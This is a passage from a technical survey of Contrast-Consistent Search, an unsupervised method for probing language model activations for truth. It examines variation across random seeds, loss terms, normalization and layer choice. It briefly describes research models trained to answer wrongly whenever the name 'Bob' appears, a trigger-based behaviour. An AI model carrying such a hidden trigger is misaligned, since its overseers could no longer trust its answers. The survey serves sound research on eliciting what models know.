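If the runs reached separate minima, as in the sentiment example, repeated runs should fall into groups. Runs within a group would give nearly the same answers, while runs from different groups would agree only as often as their two features do, which is half the time if the features are independent. Each run could have a low loss, and longer training would not bring the groups together. Averaging the weight vectors of two runs from different groups should produce a much worse probe. With a = 1 and k = 3, the average of the sentiment and truth probes has a loss of 0.126, while each probe alone has a loss of 0.002.

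Another possibility is a flat valley in the loss, where many different weight vectors are almost equally good solutions to the same problem. The leftover starting weights described in the previous section are one way this could happen. Weight vectors from different runs would have a low cosine similarity but similar losses, and their answers would differ mainly on questions close to the dividing line. The average of two such probes should also have a low loss, because if both put a text on the same side, so does their average. This kind of disagreement is much less serious than separate minima for someone who only wants answers.

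Unfinished optimization would leave some runs with a clearly higher loss than others, and their answers would still be changing when training stopped. More steps or a better learning rate should make the runs agree. Burns and colleagues say they chose a learning rate of 0.01 because it was good for consistently reaching a low loss, which suggests that not every rate was. Choosing the run with the lowest loss works as intended in this case. To diagnose unfinished optimization, the researcher has to check whether the direction or the answers are still changing, because the loss of a well-separated probe can always fall further as its weights grow.

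The last explanation is overfitting, in which runs memorize different labelings of the training pairs. Their training losses would all be low, but their losses on new pairs would be much higher, and training on more pairs should reduce the disagreement. A researcher can check for overfitting without labels by computing the CCS loss on held-out pairs. But a low held-out loss would rule out only memorization. A sentiment probe would pass the test as easily as a truth probe, because both features still separate the two halves of unseen pairs.

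## What repeated runs show about accuracy and direction

When researchers repeat CCS on the same data with different seeds, accuracy barely changes on some datasets and changes drastically on others. In the worst cases, some seeds produce a probe that is about 90% accurate, while others produce one that does no better than guessing. Fewer studies have compared the directions the runs find, and those comparisons are harder to interpret.

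### Thirty seeds on nine datasets

The most detailed figures come from Schouten and Bloem, who used activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, halfway through the model. For each of nine datasets, they trained 30 probes on the activation of the answer token, such as "positive" or "negative", and 30 more on the activation of the full stop after it. None of the probes has a bias term.

Three of the datasets contain simple factual statements: comparisons of numbers, translations from Spanish to English, and the countries that cities are in. Amazon contains product reviews, and IMDb contains film reviews. EntailmentBank, like SNLI and RTE, is about whether one statement follows from others, but its statements are about school science. The table gives accuracies in percent.

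| Dataset | Answer token: mean ± SD | Answer token: min / median / max | Full stop: mean ± SD | Full stop: min / median / max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 91 ± 0 | 92 / 92 / 92 |
| Translations | 99 ± 0 | 99 / 99 / 99 | 100 ± 1 | 99 / 99 / 99 |
| Cities | 99 ± 0 | 99 / 99 / 99 | 99 ± 0 | 98 / 98 / 99 |
| Amazon | 93 ± 0 | 94 / 94 / 94 | 93 ± 0 | 92 / 93 / 93 |
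| IMDb | 87 ± 0 | 86 / 87 / 88 | 87 ± 7 | 87 / 88 / 89 |
| EntailmentBank | 79 ± 10 | 84 / 86 / 87 | 82 ± 16 | 48 / 93 / 94 |
| SNLI | 71 ± 14 | 49 / 86 / 90 | 85 ± 6 | 81 / 85 / 93 |
| COPA | 59 ± 6 | 51 / 55 / 68 | 48 ± 2 | 47 / 47 / 52 |
| RTE | 54 ± 6 | 46 / 50 / 61 | 54 ± 7 | 45 / 57 / 68 |

The seed makes almost no difference to accuracy on the cities and Amazon datasets. At the answer token, all 30 runs scored 99% on cities and 94% on Amazon.

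On SNLI at the answer token, mean accuracy is 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points, and the runs range from 49% to 90%. On EntailmentBank at the full stop, the median run scored 93% and the worst 48%. In both cases the mean is far below the median, which suggests a group of very poor runs rather than an even scatter around the average.

The mean and standard deviation give a rough idea of how large that group is. Suppose every good run on EntailmentBank scored 93% and all the poor runs shared one lower score. If f is the share of poor runs and D is their distance below the good ones, then

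f·D = 93 − 82 and f(1 − f)·D² = 16²

The solution is f = 0.32 and D = 34, so about a third of the runs would be poor, with an accuracy of 59%. For SNLI, where good runs score 87%, the same calculation puts slightly more than half of the runs in the poor group, also at about 59%. Real accuracies vary more than this two-group estimate assumes, but it shows that failures were common, because a few unlucky seeds could not have lowered the averages this much.

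A small standard deviation can also mean that every run failed. On COPA at the full stop, all 30 runs scored between 47% and 52%. On RTE, and on COPA at the answer token, the best runs were well above the median, though random guessing would also produce some scatter around 50%.

Probes with similar accuracy can still disagree about individual questions. Two probes can disagree on at most 2% of the cities statements, but on up to 26% of the IMDb reviews. Schouten and Bloem do not report how often their runs agreed question by question. They also do not list the loss of each run, so we cannot tell whether selecting the run with the lowest loss would have discarded the poor ones.

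### Conflicts between the two sets of figures

The paper reports means and standard deviations in one table and ranges in another, and the two tables cannot describe the same runs. On EntailmentBank at the answer token, the mean is 79%, but the lowest of the 30 runs scored 84%. On IMDb at the full stop, the reported standard deviation is 7 points, but all the runs lie between 87% and 89%, so it cannot be much above 1.5 even allowing for rounding.

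The paper's figures also conflict in smaller ways. For SNLI at the answer token, it reports a median of 86%, a mean of 71% and a standard deviation of 14 over thirty runs, but that median and mean require a standard deviation of at least 15. For the comparisons, the translations and Amazon, one of the two means is about a point outside the range of the runs. Rounding might explain some of this.

The paper does not comment on these conflicts. The simplest explanation is that the two tables come from separate batches of runs, which fits the IMDb results well. If 29 runs score 88% and one scores 49%, the mean is 87% and the standard deviation is 7, matching the published values. With a failure rate of one in 30, a second batch of 30 runs has a 36% chance of containing no failures, so one batch may have included a bad seed that the other did not.

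Luck is a much worse explanation for EntailmentBank at the answer token. If good runs score 86%, the two-group calculation again puts about a third of the runs in the poor group, and the chance that another 30 seeds would include no poor runs is about 6 in a million. More likely, something besides the starting vector changed between the batches, such as the sample of questions or a training setting, or one of the tables contains an error. So it is unclear whether CCS is stable on this dataset and token. SNLI at the answer token and EntailmentBank at the full stop are better examples of instability, because both tables show a large spread for them.

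### What a given number of seeds can rule out

Even 30 identical results leave some room for failures. Suppose a share q of all starting vectors leads to a deviant probe, meaning one that is clearly different from the usual result. The chance that n runs include no deviant is

(1 − q)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest q that the runs leave open at the 95% level, which is roughly 3/n:

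| Runs with no deviant | Deviant rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 30 | up to 9.5% |
| 50 | up to 5.8% |
| 100 | up to 3.0% |

The 30 matching runs on the cities are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. One failure in 30 runs, which IMDb may have had, is compatible with a rate of up to 15%. Ten seeds are enough to reveal a problem like the one on SNLI, where about half of the runs fail, but with a failure rate of 10%, all ten runs would succeed about a third of the time.

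These limits apply to a fixed dataset, model and training recipe.

### Cosines between ten runs

Accuracy doesn't show whether two runs found the same direction. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger's 2023 post, ran CCS ten times on each dataset separately and computed the cosine between the resulting directions. Roger concludes that CCS always finds roughly the same direction, at least on the datasets where it is accurate. For UnifiedQA, these were the datasets he kept, and for GPT-J, only IMDb.

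The post shows the cosines in a chart, and the only value in its text is 0.4, which Roger considers quite large. Ten runs give 45 pairs to compare, but only ten independent results. Even if all ten found the same direction, up to 26% of starting vectors could lead to a different one.

Roger also used only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. This filter suits a study of what CCS finds when the answer is available to a linear probe, but it excludes the harder datasets, where one would expect more disagreement. Passing the filter also does not guarantee stability. In the experiments on Llama-2-7b, the best CCS probe on EntailmentBank at the full stop reached 94%, so a supervised probe would probably pass, yet about a third of the seeds seem to have failed. Roger's result may therefore depend as much on UnifiedQA, which was trained to answer questions,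 as on CCS.

Roger used a modified version of the original code and does not specify in the post whether each of his ten results comes from a single training run or from the run with the lowest loss among several. Picking the lowest-loss run can hide disagreement between single runs.

### What a cosine of 0.4 means

A cosine of 0.4 is far too large to be a coincidence, since it is about 13 times the typical cosine between random directions in UnifiedQA and 26 times in GPT-J. The two runs must have learned something in common, but their directions are still 66° apart, which is much closer to a right angle than to zero.

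Whether such probes give the same answers depends on how the data vary. Take two probes of length 1 that share a component along direction s, with a squared weight of 0.4, and put the rest of their weight on different directions a and b:

u = √0.4·s + √0.6·a and v = √0.4·s + √0.6·b

If s, a and b are at right angles, the cosine between u and v is 0.4. Suppose the differences between the two activations of each contrast pair have a standard deviation of 10 along s and 1 along a and b, with no correlation between the three directions. Each probe's score then has a variance of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 1 = 40.6, and the covariance between the two scores is 0.4 × 100 = 40, so their correlation is 40/40.6, or about 0.985.

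For Gaussian data with a mean of zero, two scores with correlation ρ have the same sign with probability

1 − arccos(ρ)/π

For ρ = 0.985 this is 94.5%, so the probes disagree on only about one question in eighteen. With other spreads, the same cosine gives completely different results:

| Standard deviation along s | Standard deviation along a and b | Correlation of scores | Prediction agreement |
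|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.985 | 94.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 63.1% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.007 | 50.2% |

In the last row, the probes agree about half the time, which is chance level, although the angle between them is the same. The part they share hardly affects their answers in this case.

CCS could produce either extreme. Training favours directions with high variance, so two runs that find the same prominent feature may differ mainly along low-variance directions that have little effect on their scores, as in the first row. But if one run finds sentiment and another finds truth, both features may have high variance, and the small component that the runs share would not make their answers agree. A cosine alone can't distinguish these cases, but the correlation between the two probes' scores, or their prediction agreement, would.

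### Probes at right angles and Burns's reply

Two probes can agree on most questions even when the cosine between their directions is zero. With the spreads in the first row of the table, the probes (s + a)/√2 and (s − a)/√2 are at right angles, but their scores correlate at 0.98 and they agree on 93.7% of questions.

Roger found something similar in real activations. He trained CCS repeatedly, forcing each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, and obtained 20 probes whose average accuracy declined only slightly. On UnifiedQA, the first two scored 92% and 91%. They can disagree only on questions that one of them gets wrong, which is at most 8% + 9% = 17% of the questions, so they must agree on at least 83%.

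Roger took the 20 probes as evidence that the model has many truth-like features and that it might be hard to identify the one corresponding to its beliefs. Burns disagreed in his reply to the post because he mostly cared about directions that classify the examples differently. His best guess was that true and false statements form two well-separated clusters. Many different planes can pass between two such clusters in a high-dimensional space.

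A comment in the same discussion gives an extreme case. If every true statement has the activation (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1, …, −1), each coordinate alone classifies every statement correctly. These classifiers always agree, even though their directions are at right angles to each other.

Burns saw another result in the post as a sign that there is only one truth-like feature in this functional sense. Roger had removed a single direction from the data, the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements, and CCS and supervised probes then both fell to about 50% accuracy. However, another commenter did the same with artificial data in which two separate dimensions each predicted the truth, and also found that no linear classifier worked well. The experiment therefore cannot show how many truth-like features there are, because a linear probe often has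 little left to use once two groups have the same mean, however many features separated them before.

Burns's argument about function is sound, and the minimum agreement of 83% supports it for the two most accurate probes. Agreement is less certain on datasets where probes are less accurate, since two probes with 75% accuracy could disagree on half of the questions. Measuring how often they actually disagree would require comparing the answers of different runs directly, which the post does not do.

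### What probes find before training

Roger also tested the random starting vectors without training them. On some of the easy datasets, their accuracy averaged about 75%. Choosing the better labelling explains only about two of the 25 points above chance, so most of the excess must come from the activations.

A simple model shows how prominent truth has to be for this to happen. Suppose the difference between the two activations of each pair is a fixed truth vector, with a plus or minus sign, plus Gaussian noise spread over many directions. Let r be the length of the truth vector divided by the typical length of the noise. The average accuracy of random probes, with the better labelling for each, is then

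½ + arctan(r)/π

An average of 75% requires r = 1, so truth accounts for half the variance in the differences. No other single direction in this model accounts for nearly as much. The starting vector is already aligned with truth or its negation closely enough to classify most questions, and training only has to strengthen that alignment. This may be why Roger's runs found similar directions, and it suggests that such easy datasets are a poor test of how sensitive CCS is to its random start.

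Burns agreed that future work should compare CCS with random probes, but he doubted that random probes would do this well on most models and datasets. He recalled results close to chance in one narrow setting he had looked at earlier. He also pointed out that in the settings where random probes do best, CCS raises accuracy from roughly 75% to 95%, which cuts errors to a fifth.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) later used a much larger random baseline. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, they drew ten million random probes for models they had trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They fixed the sign of each probe on easy questions with "Alice" and tested it on hard questions with "Bob", which avoids inflating the results by choosing the sign on the test data. They concluded that directions with reasonable discriminating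 power are "somewhat common". This supports Roger's finding, although they measured it at the last token of the prompt and did not use contrast pairs. Their main table of CCS results averages over models, so it doesn't show how much one seed differs from another.

### Seed variation in other CCS studies

Farquhar and colleagues trained CCS probes from 50 random seeds in each setting, and the results sometimes fell into two groups. In one experiment, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film review prompt. On Chinchilla, many probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word, while accuracy on sentiment was about 50%. When they did the same with questions about topics, some probes found the correct answers and others sorted by the added word.

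In another experiment, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion of the review from a character called Alice. Most of the Chinchilla seeds predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly on the real sentiment, rather than splitting into two groups as before. Agreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence that a probe tracks truth, because all the seeds can lead to the same wrong feature. The seeds were more divided with T5-FLAN-XXL, a smaller model trained to follow instructions, even though the researchers repeated Alice's opinion several times to get a clear effect.

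Fifty seeds are enough to detect two groups of probes, but they give only a rough estimate of each group's size. In the experiment where Alice gives wrong answers about companies, almost half of the probes followed her. If that was 24 of the 50, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 35% to 61%.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* describes an attempt to repeat these experiments on other models, mainly Mistral-7B, with 50 probes in each setting. The split over companies did not reappear on any of the three models tested, and accuracy was high instead. When the prompts stated Alice's opinion of a film review, the CCS probes for Mistral-7B averaged 56% accuracy on the real sentiment. Most were close to chance, and only a few had learned her opinion, so most runs must have found neither of the two features that the experiment was designed to compare.

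The same researchers also tested CCS, without planting a distracting feature in the prompts, on CommonClaim, a set of true and false statements, many of them designed to trick a model with common misconceptions. Accuracy varied slightly more across seeds with a plain prompt, which averaged 66%, than with two prompts that asked for a literal reading, which averaged 73% and 76%. The paper's tables give only averages and its charts show the spread, so these results are hard to compare with the standard deviations for Llama-2-7b. They do show that modest seed variation remains on an ordinary dataset.

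### A comparison with supervised probes

Random starts also affect probes that learn from labels. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a range of supervised probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, each trained from 100 seeds. Apart from the labels, the training was similar to that of CCS, with AdamW, 1,000 epochs and all the data in every step.

In most cases, the choice of seed mattered much less than the design of the probe. At the median seed, a simple linear probe had a test loss of 0.064, and the best design had a loss of 0.025. That difference of 0.039 is 13 times the median gain from picking the best seed, which was 0.003. Because the loss is a weighted error rate, this gain is only 0.3 percentage points.

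The seed still mattered when probes were trained with labels. The researchers noticed high variance particularly among non-linear probes, whose loss can have several local minima even with labels, and a few designs varied so much that they needed a separate chart. The seed with the best test result was also often much better than the one selected using validation data.

The typical gain of 0.003 is the difference between the selected seed and the median one, so it doesn't measure how the worst seeds performed. The same comparison would make CCS look stable on EntailmentBank at the full stop, where the best of the 30 runs scored only one point above the median, even though the worst scored 45 points below it.

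## How normalization, layer and training choices change the result

CCS studies differ in how they normalize activations, which layer and token they read, and how they train the probe. These choices can affect average accuracy and the spread across seeds differently. For example, one change might raise accuracy by five points in every run, while another might improve only the worst runs. Most studies report only averages, or the accuracy of runs selected for low loss. The main exception is Schouten and Bloem, who give standard deviations over 30 seeds for two tokens and several versions of the loss.

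### Centring the two halves separately

Without centring, CCS has a solution that ignores the questions. All the "Yes" texts share an ending, and so do all the "No" texts, so a probe can assign probabilities near 1 to the first group and near 0 to the second. The two probabilities in each pair then add up to about 1, and the loss is close to zero. The probe predicts "Yes" for every question, which gives 50% accuracy on balanced data.

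Subtracting one common mean from all the texts would make it even easier for a probe to find the solution that separates "Yes" texts from "No" texts. The two groups would lie at equal distances on opposite sides of zero, which is where CCS training pushes the two halves of a pair. If each group's own mean is subtracted instead, the average input to the sigmoid is the bias b in both groups, so no probe can score every "Yes" text above every "No" text.

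Skipping normalization would probably make results more similar across seeds. The ending of each statement is so easy to detect that most runs would produce a probe that detects it, and their accuracies would cluster tightly around 50%.

Centring the "Yes" and "No" texts separately works best when the correct answers are balanced. If "Yes" is correct for 90% of the questions, the mean of the "Yes" texts contains most of the truth signal, and centring leaves those 90% of pairs with a truth difference one ninth as large as in the other 10%. Burns and colleagues avoid this by balancing the labels when they draw their samples, which requires labels.

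### Feature scale and the first steps of training

Rescaling determines the size of the initial logits, the inputs to the sigmoid. The paper's wording allows two vector lengths. In UnifiedQA, the logits start at around 1 with the longer length and around 0.001 with the shorter.

The starting vector still matters when the logits are tiny. All the probabilities are close to 0.5, so the consistency term has almost no gradient. The confidence term lowers the smaller probability in each pair, and for centred activations this pushes the weights in the direction

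average of (x̃ʰⁱᵍʰ − x̃ˡᵒʷ)

where "high" is whichever half the random start happens to score higher. The random probe's own guesses therefore act as labels for the first step. If they match the truth on 60% of the pairs, the average contains a fifth of the full truth difference, along with whatever else those guesses have in common.

Scale also affects how fast the logits grow. AdamW's first step changes each weight by about 0.01, regardless of the gradient's size. In UnifiedQA, this can move a text's logit by up to about 8 with the longer vectors, but only by about 0.008 with the shorter ones. A logit of 8 corresponds to a probability of 0.9997, where the sigmoid is almost flat, so a run with long vectors may get stuck with its earliest answers.

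The formulas suggest that seeds should matter more with longer vectors, but this is not an experimental result. Burns and colleagues say only that the method can work without rescaling, and they base this on the accuracy of selected runs.

### Cluster normalization

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* extends the centring step to features other than the ending, to address cases such as the prompts that end in one of two random words. In those prompts, the distraction is the combination of word and ending, which differs between the two halves of a pair and is not removed by ordinary centring.

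The method has four steps:

1. Record the activations of both halves of every contrast pair.
2. Average the two halves of each pair. One half is true and the other false, so the truth signal should cancel, while features common to both halves, such as the random word, remain.
3. Group these averages with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
4. Within each cluster, subtract the mean of the "Yes" texts from each of them and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same separately for the "No" texts.

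If the clusters match the random words, the combination of word and ending is constant among the "Yes" texts of a cluster, so subtracting their mean removes it. Truth and any feature that combines it with the word remain, because each cluster contains questions with both answers. Burns and colleagues do much the same when they normalize each prompt wording separately, except that they know the groups in advance.

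The researchers applied this to layer 24 of Mistral-7B, training on 70% of the data and testing on the other 30%. They used ordinary normalization on the test data, since new examples might not belong to any training cluster. They also tested contrastive representation clustering with the top principal component (CRC-TPC), which has no random start and uses the direction along which the differences between the halves of the contrast pairs vary most. The table gives average accuracies in percent.

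| Prompts | CCS, ordinary | CCS, clustered | CRC-TPC, ordinary | CRC-TPC, clustered | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| CommonClaim, plain prompt | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 | 81 |

Clustering helps a great deal when the researchers have planted a distraction, but makes almost no difference on CommonClaim, where they planted none. CRC-TPC has no random start, so its rise from 51% to 81% shows that clustering changed the data in a useful way and that the gain for CCS does not depend on lucky seeds. The improvement was fairly consistent across six models, but with Phi-2, clustering lowered accuracy at the main layer in the experiment with Alice's opinion.

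The averages do not show whether clustering makes results consistent across seeds. An average of 77% on the random-word prompts could come from every run scoring 77%, with a standard deviation of zero. It could also come from 61% of the runs matching logistic regression at 94% while the rest score at chance (50%), with a standard deviation of 21 points.

Another concern is that the researchers allow clusters as small as five pairs. If all five questions have the same correct answer, subtracting the mean removes their truth signal completely. With balanced and independent answers, this happens to one in sixteen five-pair clusters.

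### Which layer to read

Burns and colleagues usually ran CCS on the last layer, but they also tested every second layer of their six models and averaged the accuracy over datasets. For T5 and UnifiedQA, the middle layers gave higher accuracy than those at the end. Both models have an encoder, which reads the input, followed by a decoder, which writes the output, so the middle of the network includes the end of the encoder.

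The difference between the encoder and the decoder was larger when the researchers put a series of questions with absurd answers before each prompt. CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8% with UnifiedQA's encoder but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% with its decoder. The accuracy of the model's own answers fell by a similar amount.

These are average accuracies, and the paper's standard procedure keeps only the lowest-loss run out of ten. They show which layers can produce a good probe, but a layer could still have very high accuracy even if nine of its ten runs failed.

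How researchers choose a layer also matters. Burns and colleagues chose between the encoder and decoder without labels, by checking which generally gave a lower unsupervised loss. The cluster normalization study used a layer three quarters of the way through each model for its main results because preliminary probes had been more accurate between 50% and 90% of the depth, and measuring that accuracy required labels.

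Choosing a layer by accuracy can also favor one that happened to get a lucky seed. Suppose ten layers are equally good and accuracy at each has a standard deviation of 5 points across seeds. If a researcher trains one probe per layer, the best of the ten will score, on average, nearly 8 points above the mean on those test questions. Retraining at the chosen layer with new seeds would remove this advantage.

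### Which token to read

The original experiments usually place the answer at the end of the text, and CCS reads the last token. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger tested whether this matters by adding a suffix after the answer. Some texts received only a full stop, while others ended in "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:".

The suffixes had no effect on UnifiedQA. On the last layer of GPT-J, the full stop did not reduce CCS's accuracy, but the longer suffixes reduced it a lot. They did less damage eight layers earlier, and the two layers performed about equally well without a distracting suffix. Roger therefore recommends intermediate layers for models of this type.

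Roger's tentative explanation is that GPT-J discards abstract information near its last layer if it isn't useful for predicting the next token. But he says he cannot explain why logistic regression still worked on the last layer with the distracting suffixes. It did work, so the truth must still have been available to a linear probe. The truth may have become less prominent than other differences between the texts, which would hurt CCS more than logistic regression because CCS has no labels to guide it.

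Burns and colleagues had moved the answer away from the end in a different model, DeBERTa. They put the word "positive" or "negative" before an Amazon review and read the last token after the review. CCS reached 93.7%, almost the same as with the answer at the end. DeBERTa is an encoder, so every token can attend to the text before and after it. But the last token in GPT-J can also attend to everything before it, so reading direction alone cannot explain why the suffixes caused trouble.

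Roger used ten seeds in all his experiments, but he describes the suffix results only as changes in accuracy. A lower average could mean that every run got somewhat worse or that more runs failed completely.

Across 30 seeds on Llama-2-7b, probes are about equally stable overall at the answer token and at the full stop. Averaged over the nine datasets, the standard deviation of accuracy is 4.0 points at the answer token and 4.3 at the full stop, with mean accuracies of 82.3% and 82.1%.

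The effect of token choice varies widely between datasets. On SNLI, moving from the answer token to the full stop cuts the standard deviation from 14 points to 6 and raises the worst run from 49% to 81%, but lowers the median from 86% to 85%. On EntailmentBank, the same move raises the median from 86% to 93% but introduces runs as low as 48%. The published figures for EntailmentBank's answer token conflict, so SNLI is the safer example. Choosing the token by median accuracy would give the less stable option on both datasets.

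### Removing one term of the loss

To see whether the two-part loss itself caused the differences between seeds, Schouten and Bloem trained probes with only one of its two terms on the five datasets where CCS had worked well. They also tried two changes to the training, fixing the weight vector's length at 1 and removing every direction along which the training activations do not vary. Accuracies are in percent, with standard deviations across seeds.

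| Dataset | Full loss | Confidence only | Consistency only | Consistency only, both changes | Full loss, both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 | 66 ± 11 | 59 ± 7 | 100 ± 0 |
| Translations | 99 ± 0 | 96 ± 8 | 64 ± 13 | 74 ± 14 | 99 ± 0 |
| Cities | 99 ± 0 | 98 ± 4 | 70 ± 14 | 67 ± 12 | 99 ± 0 |
| Amazon | 93 ± 0 | 94 ± 0 | 67 ± 9 | 64 ± 9 | 94 ± 0 |
| IMDb | 87 ± 0 | 81 ± 9 | 60 ± 6 | 58 ± 7 | 87 ± 1 |

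Removing the confidence term from the loss lowers accuracy much more than removing the consistency term. On IMDb, the consistency term alone gives 60% accuracy, while the confidence term alone gives 81%. The full loss gives almost identical results for every seed, but removing either term makes accuracy more variable on most datasets.

Even with the two changes, which rule out a zero weight vector and directions where every training input is zero, accuracy with the consistency term alone stays low. This suggests that the confidence term does more than stop the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

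The consistency loss is exactly zero whenever θ·(x̃⁺ + x̃⁻) = 0 for every pair. With 600 pairs and 4,096 dimensions, the centred activations can vary along 1,198 directions, but the sums of the two halves vary along at most 599. That leaves at least 599 directions with zero consistency loss, whether or not they are related to truth. The random start largely decides which of them a run ends up with, which helps explain the wide spread across seeds.

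The confidence term alone performs well partly because Schouten and Bloem's probes have no bias and their data are centred. The average input to the sigmoid is therefore zero, so no probe can give every text a probability near 0. The original CCS probe has a bias, and a very negative bias would produce this useless solution. The confidence term alone may therefore not perform as well in the original setup.

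The last column shows that neither the length of the weight vector nor the leftover part of the starting vector matters much for accuracy on these datasets. The experiment leaves out the datasets with the most seed variation, such as SNLI, so it shows that both terms help keep CCS stable on easy data but not why some runs fail on harder data.

### The pull towards high-variance directions

The confidence term falls only if the inputs to the sigmoid move away from zero. A weight vector of fixed length does this by pointing in a direction along which the activations vary widely. Schouten and Bloem therefore expected the term to pull probes towards the top principal components, the directions that account for most of the variance.

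Researchers measured how much of each probe's weight vector lies within the space spanned by the first K principal components. The measure is 0 if the vector is at right angles to all of them and 1 if it lies entirely within that space. On IMDb, averaged over 30 seeds, probes trained only for consistency scored close to 0, and probes trained with the full loss scored higher. Probes trained with only the confidence term had an average cosine of over 0.5 with the first component, far more than a random direction would have.

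The confidence term corrects a weakness of the consistency term. Suppose one direction gives the two halves of a pair sigmoid inputs of 0.01 and 0.01, and another gives them 2 and −1.8. The first direction doesn't separate the halves at all, but its consistency loss is only 0.000025 because both probabilities are about 0.5025. The second separates them clearly, but its consistency loss is 0.0005, 20 times higher. The confidence loss is lower for the second direction, at about 0.02 compared with 0.25 for the first.

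Schouten and Bloem conclude that consistency relative to the variance in a direction is what matters. They regard the confidence term as an imperfect way to capture this, because it favours high-variance directions even when the feature that distinguishes the two halves is less prominent.

CCS can still find a direction other than the one with the greatest variance in the pair differences. On the cities dataset at the full stop, the direction with the greatest variance gives 51% accuracy and the second gives 97%, while all 30 CCS runs scored 98% or 99%. The consistency term probably steered them away from the first direction, since the difference between the two halves of a pair can vary widely even when the halves are not opposites.

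The measurements of this pull are averages over seeds, so they do not show whether individual runs found the same direction. Two runs could each have a cosine of 0.5 with the first component and still point in different directions.

### The midpoint-displacement loss

*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* turns its account of CCS, as a balance between small midpoints and large distances within pairs, into a loss of its own, the midpoint-displacement loss. The displacement is the vector from one half of a pair to the other. A simple loss of this type, for a weight vector of length 1, is

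λ · average of (θ·midpoint)² − (1 − λ) · average of (θ·displacement)²

where λ sets the balance between the two goals.

A loss made only of squares like these makes results more repeatable. Its only local minima among unit-length vectors are the best direction and its negation, unless several directions tie for best, so gradient descent from almost any random start will eventually reach one of the two. The CCS loss can have additional minima, as in the example with sentiment and truth.

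However, with a λ close to 0, every run would find the direction with the largest displacements, whatever it represents. The experiments with this loss keep only the run with the lowest loss out of ten, so they are better evidence of accuracy than of the spread across seeds. Schouten and Bloem argue that both parts of the trade-off should be relative to the variance, which would reduce the tendency to find prominent but irrelevant features.

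### Weight decay and overconfident probes

CCS probes can be accurate on new questions while scoring poorly on their training objective. Roger found that the unsupervised loss on test data was sometimes above 0.2, his benchmark for a trivial probe. On COPA with UnifiedQA, many averaged predictions for the test questions were close to 0.5. The probe often gave both answers to a question a high probability of being true, or gave both a low probability.

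Such a probe can still classify answers correctly. If p⁺ is 0.99 and p⁻ is 0.9, p⁺ is correctly the higher of the two whenever the right answer is "Yes", but the loss is about 1.6 and the averaged prediction is only 0.545. If one pair in eight has these values, the test loss is about 0.2 even if every other pair has zero loss.

Roger interprets this as severe overfitting and recommends more data or stronger regularization. When he removed AdamW's default weight decay, the test loss became much worse and accuracy fell somewhat. The effect is surprisingly large given how little this decay shrinks the weights. Roger used modified code, so other settings may have contributed. He gives no figures for how weight decay affected agreement between seeds.

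In his reply to the post, Burns said that he did not consider the distinction between training and test data essential. CCS needs no labels, so a user could include the questions of interest in the training set. That would avoid having to generalize to new questions, but it would not solve memorization, because a probe that has memorized arbitrary answers is no more reliable on its training questions than on others.

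Training on more varied data makes memorization harder. Burns and colleagues found that training one probe on all their datasets together raised average accuracy only from 71.2% to 71.5%. Accuracy rose from 77.6% to 84.8% for T0, which had seen most of the datasets during its training, but fell from 62.1% to 60.1% for RoBERTa. These are again results for selected runs, so we don't know whether the extra data made individual seeds more alike.

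### Encoders and autoregressive models

CCS has a reputation for working poorly on autoregressive models, which read text from left to right and predict the next token. Burns and colleagues tested only one such model, GPT-J, on which CCS averaged 61.7% accuracy and logistic regression 78.1%, a gap of about 16 points. The gap was 13 points for T5 and 8 for both UnifiedQA and DeBERTa. But RoBERTa, an encoder, had an even larger gap of 18 points, so GPT-J's result may have causes other than its reading direction.

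Bashkansky and colleagues investigated why CCS performs poorly on autoregressive models, and they improved its performance by replicating earlier work by Belrose and Mallen. This suggests that the problem can be at least partly fixed, but better performance does not necessarily mean that seeds agree more often.

Llama-2-7b is also autoregressive, and on several datasets all 30 seeds gave almost the same accuracy. For Mistral-7B, another autoregressive model, the spread across 50 runs was modest on CommonClaim. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the spread was so wide that *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* draws no conclusions from those results. The researchers had also found many ambiguous questions in TruthfulQA when they checked it by hand.

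## Comparison with methods that need no random start

Like CCS, some other methods find a direction from contrast pairs, but they use linear algebra and need no random starting vector. If they are about as accurate as CCS, a researcher can use them instead and avoid seed variation. Comparing them with CCS also helps separate the contribution of the CCS loss from that of the contrast pairs.

### The top principal component of the differences

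The simplest alternative that Burns and colleagues tested is CRC-TPC, which has four steps:

1. Normalize the "Yes" and "No" activations separately, as for CCS.
2. Subtract one half of each pair from the other: cᵢ = x̃ᵢ⁺ − x̃ᵢ⁻.
3. Find the unit vector w along which these differences vary most.
4. Put the pairs with w·cᵢ above zero in one group and those with w·cᵢ below zero in the other.

CCS also answers according to the sign of θ·(x̃⁺ − x̃⁻), so the two methods differ only in the direction they use.

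Centring gives the differences a mean of zero. If M is the average of cᵢcᵢᵀ, the variance along w is therefore wᵀMw. M is symmetric, so it has a full set of eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … at right angles to each other, where Mvₖ = λₖvₖ and λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. Writing aₖ for the component of w along vₖ gives

wᵀMw = λ₁a₁² + λ₂a₂² + …, with a₁² + a₂² + … = 1

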